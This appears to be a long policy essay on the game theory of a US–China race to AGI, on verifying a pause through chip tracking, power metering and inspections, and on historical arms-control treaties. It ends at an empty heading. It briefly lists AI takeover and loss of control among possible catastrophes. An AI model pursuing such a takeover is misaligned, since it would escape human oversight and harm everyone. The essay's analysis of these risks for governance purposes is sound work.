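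Small interim gains from racing can overturn this result. Suppose a mutual race earns each country 0.1 a year more than joint caution. If h is 10 percent, they can expect nine years of interim returns before AGI, so racing is worth an extra 0.9. That offsets nearly all of c, and cooperation fails. A long wait for AGI helps only if the interim returns from caution are about as high as those from racing.

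The calculation also favors cooperation by assuming that the rival notices a breach after one year and that the cheater's head start then disappears. In practice, a country that raced for a year would keep what it had learned.

### Where the model is most fragile

Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications, including having only two players, simultaneous decisions, and a fixed yearly chance of AGI. Three others could change which game the countries are playing.

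The model uses the same c whether one country accelerates or both do. But two hurried projects may be more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong and each would push the other to cut corners. If c is 1 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do, the payoffs become T=7, R=6, S=3 and P=2. The game is then chicken, in which a country whose rival accelerates does better by holding back than by accelerating too.

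The model also gives both countries the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be more focused on building the most advanced models, and China on spreading them through its economy. Suppose second place is worth 8 to China but only 2 to the United States, and c is 1. China's boundary is 0.5, so it prefers to be cautious if the United States is. But the United States has a boundary of 2, so it accelerates whatever China does, and China has to follow.

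In that situation, an enforcer that could bind only the United States would be enough to stop the race. American supporters of racing usually assume the reverse, that China is the country nobody could restrain. China's five-year plan gives them some support, because it refers to commanding heights, and a government content with second place would be unlikely to use that phrase.

Finally, the danger in the model does not depend on the size of the prize. A technology powerful enough to make A very large might also be dangerous enough to make c very large. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the main argument that the race is a trust dilemma depends on it.

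### The argument for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence, which are that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that if these assumptions are true, a state has to survive three dangers to win.

Rivals might attack a state before its military AI project is finished. The state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand the technology, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would need huge data centres and a lot of power, which would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Good security would stop rivals from stealing the research and erasing the lead,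 but it would also give them more reason to attack.

The state could also lose control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that it is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, so an advantage large enough to defeat every other military probably requires a sudden jump. That would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system this powerful would do the most harm.

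The last danger is that an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, could overpower the rest of the country as easily as they could overpower a foreign enemy.

In RAND's terms, c grows with A − B, the difference between winning and losing. Suppose c is always 0.3 times A − B, and x is 0.25. The boundary is then 0.25 times A − B, which is always less than c, so the game is a trust dilemma however large the prize becomes. A supporter of racing therefore can't show that it is a prisoner's dilemma by arguing that the stakes are enormous.

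Decision-makers do not have equal reason to fear the three dangers. A concentration of power is a disaster for citizens, but a leader who expects to hold that power may see it as a benefit. An attack by a rival is a danger only if the rival is willing to risk nuclear war, and it may not be. Loss of control is the most general danger because it threatens the winner regardless of its form of government.

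The argument is also weaker if AI improves gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a slow transition brings no decisive advantage, so states would have no reason to race. But states might still race for wealth or an ordinary military edge. The prize and the danger would both be smaller, and c might not stay above the boundary.

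Even a clear trust dilemma can end in a race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build it. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10 percent.

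### Slowing down or not building at all

Restraint also means something different in each model. In RAND's model, restrained countries still build AGI, but more carefully, and one of them comes second. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. A government with the same beliefs and preferences throughout can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over the pace of development and a trust dilemma over whether to build superintelligence at all.

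Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10, a catastrophe −90, and a world without AGI 0. A careful project has an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hurried one 15 percent. If either country hurries, the overall risk is 15 percent, and a country that hurries alone has a 75 percent chance of being first. A country that builds while its rival does not can afford to be careful. The payoffs are then:

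| | Agreement to build carefully | Agreement not to build |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | −9.25 | −1 |
| **R** | −9.9 | 0 |
| **P** | −13.5 | −13.5 |
| **S** | −17.75 | −18.8 |

Either country would break an agreement to build AGI carefully, because the better odds of winning outweigh an extra four percentage points of risk. But if they trusted each other, both would keep an agreement not to build it, because even certain victory wouldn't justify an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A ban may therefore be easier to sustain than an agreement to build carefully, though it also requires both countries to give up any benefits of AGI.

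If W is the gain from winning and K is the loss from a catastrophe, building alone is worse than nobody building when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + K). With W at 10 and K at 90, this threshold is 10 percent. It is 50 percent if the loss equals the gain, and 1 percent if the loss is 99 times the gain.

The harm from a rival's victory does not appear in this formula, because it doesn't occur if the rival also holds back. Fear of losing therefore can't turn an agreement not to build into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make trust almost impossible. In the example, where losing is worth −10, each country needs to be about 84 percent confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If losing is worth −1,000, it needs to be 99.8 percent confident.

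### The size of the danger and who believes in it

Much of the dispute about which game states are playing is therefore a dispute about c. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the supporters' view as a prisoner's dilemma, with T=4, R=3, P=2 and S=0, and then argue that it understates the cost of racing. They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe:

- An AI system with the wrong goals takes power.
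- Someone uses an obedient system to dominate the world.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller shocks adds up to a collapse.
- People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control.

These depend on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Five independent risks of 3 percent each would combine to about 14 percent, above the 10 percent limit in the example. But c includes only the risk that restraint would prevent. If slower development merely postponed most of these dangers, c could be small even though the total risk was large.

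Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of racing argue that research on controlling AI depends on having advanced systems to study, and perhaps to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety work too. AGI might also cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone those benefits. But many researchers expect a race to shift effort from safety to speed. Nobody can measure c before AGI exists, so governments will have to act on estimates that reasonable people can reject.

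Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether AGI would let the winner dominate everyone else. If it would not, the prize is smaller, but so are some of the dangers, since rivals would have less reason to start a war. These two changes have opposite effects on which game best describes the race. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible, partly because a state's own actions affect what its opponent does.

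Leaders act on the danger they perceive. Suppose the American government thinks c is 1 and the Chinese government thinks it is 3, with the other values as before. The Americans accelerate whatever China does, and China accelerates in response, so one government's fear is not enough to prevent a race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same assessment, and conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each side knows the risk, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

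Rivalry can also change the game, even when states agree about the danger. Suppose that in the trust dilemma with R=5, T=3, P=1 and S=0, each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own because it cares about being ahead. Joint restraint is then worth only 2.5 to each state, while building alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets nothing. Building together is worth 0.5, and showing restraint while the rival builds is worth −1.5. The states now face a prisoner's dilemma, though they would have trusted each other if they had cared only about their own welfare. If leaders mean what they say about winning, it may be a mistake to infer their preferences from the dangers alone.

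### The perceptual dilemma

Two governments could both think c is 3 and still race because each believed the other thought it was 1. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) argued that something like this happened with nuclear weapons. He surveyed members of the United States Senate and people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public declarations by both governments. He concluded that the two sides held different and inaccurate pictures of the game, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma share one payoff table.

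Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defines this "perceptual dilemma" by three conditions. Both sides like mutual arms reductions best, both see disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, and each thinks the other would most like to arm alone. The first two conditions describe a trust dilemma, and the third explains why neither side trusts the other.

For the later study, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and interpreted the evidence as favouring a perceptual dilemma. But in another survey, Australian federal parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and members of peace groups saw the superpowers in a prisoner's dilemma more often than in a perceptual one, and often thought both were aggressive.

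None of these surveys can establish what the leaders wanted. A senator risks nothing by telling a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best, and the Soviet stand-ins had no control over missiles. The Australians and Israelis could report only how the superpowers looked from outside. Plous also accepts that Soviet and American preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. The studies are better evidence that rivals can misread each other than that the whole nuclear arms race was a misunderstanding.

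Where the misunderstanding exists, it tends to confirm itself. A builds because it expects B to build. B takes this as proof that A wanted to build all along, so B builds too, and A draws the same conclusion about B. To an outside observer, the race looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

Plous suggests that one side could test whether a race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma by taking a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit. Suppose A and B are in a trust dilemma where each gets 1 a year if both race and 5 a year if both stop. If A stops for one year while B continues, A loses 1. If B then stops too, A gains 4 a year from the following year, which is worth 36 at a discount factor of 0.9. The test is therefore worth trying if A thinks there is at least a 3 percent chance that B will respond. But if being exposed for a year is worth −1,000 to A, A would lose more than it could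 gain even if B were certain to respond.

Such experiments therefore suit weapons that a state can survive without for a while. A power could delay fielding one kind of autonomous drone for a year and see whether its rival did the same. But it would be reckless to stop work on a technology that might give the rival a decisive advantage within that year.

### What each game requires of an enforcer

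States in a Deadlock have no use for an enforcer. Some military uses of AI, such as automated supply systems, are probably Deadlocks, and a proposal to control all military AI would cover them too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint requires a penalty for building, but the penalty can be smaller than it first seems. In RAND's example with c at 1, an expected penalty above 1 makes joint caution stable because it removes the gain from accelerating alone. An expected penalty above 2 makes caution the best choice even against a rival that accelerates.

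The penalty needed rises quickly with the prize. If being first is worth 1,000 instead of 10 and c is still 1, the expected penalty must exceed 248.5 to make joint caution stable. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the danger grows with the prize, and c is 0.3 times the difference between first and second place, joint caution is stable without any penalty. The need for an enforcer over AGI can therefore be very large or zero, depending on how the danger is assumed to change with the prize.

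Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence would probably need little enforcement. No state would want to break it unless it thought others were doing so, and fear of a mutually ruinous race might be enough to deter violations. The parties would need a way to reassure each other, which an international body might provide by inspecting them and publishing its findings, even if it had no power to punish. The same is true in a perceptual dilemma.

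An enforcer could still help in a trust dilemma. In RAND's example, when c is 3, each country must be 67 percent confident that the other will be cautious. An expected penalty of 1 lowers the required confidence to 33 percent, so a modest threat of sanctions could compensate for poor information.

An enforcer would also protect against a change of government in either country. A leader who discounted the danger, or cared more about being ahead, would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If each new government had a 10 percent chance of taking that view, the chance that ten in a row would prefer restraint is about 35 percent. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, this is the best remaining argument for an enforcer. It is much weaker if the evidence of danger grows over time, because later governments would then be less likely to dismiss it.

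In the chicken example, where c rises from 1 to 4 if both countries accelerate, an expected penalty above 1 would make caution the best choice for both. Without that penalty, the more reckless country may get its way by convincing the other that it will not stop.

The race for autonomous weapons is the clearest prisoner's dilemma in military AI, but it may also be the one states can best manage without an enforcer. A lead in drones is usually temporary, a state that falls behind can often recover, and its rival has to consider how that state will respond next year. AGI is harder to manage this way because a single breach of an agreement might end the race, and because governments could agree completely about how powerful the technology is and still disagree about whether anyone should want to win.

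## Whether a secret breach could be detected and answered in time

If a single breach could end the race to AGI, each side must discover the other's cheating in time to respond. A state could reassure its rival by letting inspectors go anywhere, but even states that intend to keep an agreement often refuse, because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

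### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this trade-off between transparency and security as the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, though rivals could have reached the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. A state can choose to let its rival see what it is doing, so the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, doesn't account for why agreements are rare.

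In one model of arms control, one state may build weapons and the other tries to find out whether it has. The first state can stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. Openness makes a breach easier to detect, but it may also help the rival in a war or an arms race. An agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or rearm.

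A simplified version using the running example's payoffs shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a cheat gets T if nobody notices in time and P if the other side does. A state gains nothing by cheating when the chance of timely detection, q, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 50 percent. Now suppose that the same inspections make an attack worth 1 + gq to the inspecting state, where g measures how useful the inspectors' discoveries are in a war. That state will keep the agreement, worth 3, as long as q is no more than 2/g. If g is 3, any q between 50 and 67 percent will work. If g is 5, the limit is 40 percent, which is below the 50 percent needed to deter cheating, so no level of inspection will work.

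If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, g would be zero. Coe and Vaynman show that some level of inspection would then always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see a breach at once and could respond as well as it could have without an agreement, though this is less reassuring if it has dismantled the laboratories it would need to respond. An inspection device that reveals less about anything other than compliance can therefore be as useful as one that is better at finding violations.

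The trade-off is worse when a banned activity is small, quick and close to other secrets. Inspectors would enforce a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs by visiting a few large plants. To stop states from turning that material into bombs, they would have to search many military bases, where a small team could pass off its work as tests of conventional explosives. Stricter limits also need closer inspection, because hidden warheads matter most when every state is supposed to have none.

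### Evidence from three arms races

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. Saddam had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without putting Saddam's security at risk. That is a strong claim, since it assumes that such proof would have satisfied the United States, and they also note that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

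Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover that Britain's stocks of war material were dangerously low. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

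During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but satellites later made the similar SALT I agreement possible without inspectors. The INF Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify because it banned mobile missiles, which could be hidden from satellites. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them itself, and the two sides settled on more limited ones. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

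These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off could explain a great deal, though the figure doesn't show how much of that spending it caused. The INF case also suggests that political will affects how serious the trade-off seems. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they decided that the army's secrecy was hiding waste and incompetence. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before verification can help. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book finds that changes of leader and social unrest can make arms control possible.

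### How long a pause could last

Coe and Vaynman ask whether an agreement is possible at all. Gan, in a working paper dated November 2026, asks how long an agreement could last if two rivals, such as the United States and China, paused AI development while their stock of chips kept growing. The danger is a breakout, a secret breach meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until it is too late to respond.

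In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. About 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If the leader can restart immediately, it has the whole 12 months to respond.

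In prisoner's dilemma notation, Gan's payoffs are T=3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers, R=2.5 for joint restraint, P=1.0 for a race and S=0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. He assumes that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and would have half the control if both paused or both raced. He also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. He subtracts 0.2 for pausing and 0.8 for development. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

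A country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own programme, and both get P. This threat is credible because racing is worth more than waiting (1.0 against 0.6). Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would discover a continuing breach. The chance that a breach stays hidden for a window of w months is e^(−mw), and cheating doesn't pay when

e^(−mw) ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

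The right side is 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68, so m must be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

But monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Joint restraint gives each country only 1.5 more than a race does, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. That level of monitoring is just enough to deter a breakout when w is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

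The window shrinks during the pause because computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of restraint after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
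| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can't be sustained after month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, but Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breach, but both countries would prefer a race worth 1.0 to an agreement worth 0.7.

If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last through month 31.8. The model stops there because the 36-month pause would end before a later breakout could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, which they don't have even at the start, so they could never sustain an agreement. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

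### The limits of deterrence in the model

With just enough monitoring to deter a breakout, 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. Inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a breach at the start of the pause. This level of monitoring deters cheating only because a government that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if caught. A government that expected to gain more, or cared less about losing, might cheat anyway.

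More monitoring would reduce that chance, but not by much at a level of spending both countries would accept. To cut it to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even if both spent their entire gain on monitoring, about half of all breakouts would succeed. The problem would be worse if a breakout gave a decisive advantage. With T at 20 and everything else unchanged, the countries would need a response window of about 46 months.

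Gan calls his inputs illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts. No data exist on how much governments value control of advanced AI or what it would cost to detect a secret project. This is a new working paper. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, though he says he checked everything himself.

Different assumptions can change the result completely:

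- **The risk of catastrophe:** The AI Futures Project's scenario puts the risk from full-speed development at 75 percent. With risks that high, the leader would at first rather wait than race, as in chicken, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.
- **The follower's strength:** A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so cooperation could never begin at the assumed cost. It could begin at half the cost.
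- **The meaning of victory:** Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. In his simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after the pause ends. If only that mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

Gan's cost of monitoring includes money and effort but not the secrets that inspectors learn, so it also leaves out Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. If those secrets raised the cost from 27m to 37m, the countries would need a window of about 9.4 months, and cooperation would end around month nine.

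Monitoring has to improve for as long as computing power grows, and of the conclusions here, this one depends least on the exact numbers. A cap on chip production would remove this need in the model, though a secret project might still find more efficient methods. The parties could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify it. This would make restraint more valuable, and cooperation in Gan's example would then last through month 25.5.

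### Chips and data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying limits on AI. Inspectors would have to watch the chips they know about, track new ones and find hidden ones. The first two tasks look manageable. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, only ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the memory the chips need. If inspectors couldn't tell what a known data centre was doing, they could cut its power. This judgement considers only the technology, not whether governments and companies would allow these measures.

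Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI has used public records and satellite images to locate data centres that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more of the chips, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources.

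Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. MIRI's draft agreement would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 of these chips. At the chip speeds used earlier, a site with 10,000 could complete a banned training run in about three days. Inspectors would need informants, sales records or electricity data to find a site slightly too small for satellites to recognise.

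### Training inside known data centres

A state might hide forbidden training in a data centre it had declared, because the same chips can train a model and run a finished one for customers. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to measure power, heat and network traffic continuously, and perhaps to slow the connections between chips so that large training runs become impractical. They note that American meat plants already can't slaughter animals without a government inspector present.

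*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter outside the chips that can detect training disguised as ordinary customer use. The meter picks up the regular rhythm produced when many chips complete each step of training together, and it caught most disguised runs within a day. That is far faster than the average of 31 months in Gan's example, but the method works only in data centres where inspectors have installed a meter. The result also covers only synchronised training, so a developer might try to avoid producing the rhythm by letting chips work at different times.

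Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation to check that it gives the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this option, but warns that progress in linking distant data centres could make small sites useful for large training runs. Inspectors would then have to monitor many more buildings.

An extra processor attached to each AI chip might avoid much of the trade-off between transparency and security. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes such a processor, which could prove what a chip had done or block forbidden work. If it revealed nothing else, it would reduce g in the earlier example.

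Each country would have to trust the device. The rivals could design it together, or each could supply a processor and have the system shut down if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some devices apart. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100. Someone who wanted to steal a powerful model might need to compromise only one device. Nobody has yet deployed such a system for international verification.

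### Research, small models and weapons

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged what states could verify in July 2025 and what they might be able to verify after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | In July 2025 | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
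| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites and that better methods would quickly reduce the computing that training needs. Their plan for data centres requires new monitoring hardware and a jointly verified centre that could check records without exposing them. The power-meter result is progress towards such a system, but it doesn't show that rival governments could run all of it.

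Limits on chips may not last if researchers keep finding ways to need fewer of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an investigation which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers a group of chips that small "effectively undetectable". But researchers often need far more computing power to confirm that an idea works at full scale, which gives inspectors another chance to notice the work.

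For the rest, inspectors would depend largely on people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including resident auditors, automated code reviews, undercover operations and rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial regulator has already paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But lie detectors are unreliable, and an AI that reviews code might be fooled. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut research on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. But AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

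The sensor used under the INF Treaty worked because a banned missile was physically different from a permitted one. But a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left. To be certain of compliance, inspectors would need continuing access to the software of weapons in service, which few armed forces would allow.

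Poor verification is less dangerous for drones than for AGI, because a lead in drones is usually temporary. An AGI project is easier to find today because it probably requires so much computing, but each improvement in efficiency makes such a project harder to find.

### Would a world government solve the problem?

A world government could inspect countries without their permission. In Gan's example, inspections could then continue at month 24, even though they would leave each country with 0.7, less than it would get from a race. The two countries might resent this, but the rest of the world could reasonably want it, since everyone would share the risk of catastrophe.

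A world government could also impose heavier punishments. Suppose a country caught cheating at month 24 lost an additional 5. The government could then deter a breach with about a quarter of the monitoring otherwise needed. But with only that much monitoring, 90 percent of attempted breaches would succeed, so severe punishment is a poor substitute for inspection if even one leader might ignore the threat.

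Inspectors with a legal right to enter any site still need to know where to look. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, but none has ever done so. A world government might be more willing to use such a right, but it would still have to find a small group of chips in an ordinary building. Regional officials could also hide a programme from it, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons from the other parties to the treaty banning them.

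Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state had complied. States would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that no rival had infiltrated it. They would find this hardest to believe while a world government was being founded, when they still had armies and an enemy could use what inspectors learned. Later, a regional government that opposed the central one would have the same reason Saddam had to obstruct inspectors.

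One advantage of a world government is that it could close an illegal laboratory by force instead of restarting a race, so it might still be able to act after a secret project had overtaken everyone else. It would lose that ability if the project produced something its forces couldn't defeat. If every state had disarmed and stopped advanced AI research, even a small project might manage this. The government could protect itself by secretly keeping more advanced AI of its own, but then nobody could inspect that AI.

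## What agreements between major powers have achieved

No world government has ever existed, so the evidence about restraint in arms races comes from agreements that rival states made and had to enforce themselves. This evidence is hard to interpret because states choose which agreements to sign.

### Compliance and depth

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the 1990s, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that the threat of punishment has little to do with this. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) that many treaties may be easy to keep because they require so little. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

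Suppose a state plans to build 100 missiles. If a treaty sets a limit of 100, the state will comply, but the treaty will change nothing. If the limit is 40 and the state builds 50, it has broken the treaty but has half as many missiles as it planned. The first treaty would look better if judged only by violations, even though only the second reduced the number of missiles.

Deeper agreements usually need more enforcement, because states have more to gain by cheating. If a state would gain only 0.2 by breaking a shallow treaty, an expected penalty just above 0.2 is enough to deter it, whereas the running example requires one just above 2. A hundred shallow treaties kept without any punishment would therefore be little evidence of what it takes to sustain a deep one. To judge an arms treaty, one has to estimate what its members would have built without it.

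### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large new fleets. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished or under construction, if the others made cuts too. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the three powers signed with France and Italy in February 1922, capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships:

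| | Tons |
|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the powers agreed not to start building any for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to strengthen their bases on many of their Pacific islands. That made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan, so Japan could more safely accept a smaller fleet.

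The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Members told each other when they began a ship and how large it would be, and relied on naval attachés and spies to check these reports. This mostly worked for battleships, but smaller breaches were easier to hide. Italy and Japan built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit and understated their weight. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it was too heavy but let the matter drop.

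The treaty changed what governments did more than most treaties do. In 1924 the American navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which had been about three quarters complete when work stopped, and this suggests that the government gave up a ship it had wanted. But Congress was already reluctant to pay for the rest of the fleet, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. All three powers would probably have built less than they had planned even without a treaty. They also shifted some of their rivalry to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, which wasn't limited until a second agreement in 1930.

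Battleships met many of the conditions for cooperation listed earlier. Only a few states could build them, rivals could see them being built, and a state that fell behind had years to respond. The parties also settled the terms quickly. American codebreakers were reading Japanese telegrams and knew Japan would accept 60 percent of the American tonnage, though its delegates were asking for 70.

Those terms weakened the treaty. A state that gets less from an agreement needs more patience to keep it, and many Japanese naval officers had never accepted the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, at almost twice the old size limit. The United States had already started building up to its own treaty limits in 1934 and went beyond them in 1938. Everyone could see that the race had resumed, although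 Japan hid the *Yamato*'s size so well that American intelligence underestimated the ship for most of the coming war.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. His advisers thought such weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The convention was therefore a shallow agreement for the United States, in that it required little change. It took effect in 1975, and its members, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, promised not to develop, make or store germs and toxins in types or quantities that had no peaceful purpose.

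The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections or create an organisation to carry them out. A member that suspected another of violating it could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Any member could leave with three months' notice, but the Soviet government stayed in and violated it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Tens of thousands of people worked there and at military sites on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox.

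In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but disputes over access ended the visits within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

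Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the treaty took effect. With R=3, P=1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of later retaliation can deter a breach hidden for that long only if T is below about 3.6. The threat would therefore have worked only if the Soviet government saw almost no advantage in having the weapons alone.

The United States did not retaliate by restarting its own programme. It still had its nuclear weapons, so the payoff for being cheated, S, was not disastrous. The convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but this did not cause a new arms race. Without inspections, American restraint had not reassured Soviet officials. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991.

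Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of inspections before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss real violations while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Violations are hard to detect in this field because a weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine laboratory.

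### The INF Treaty

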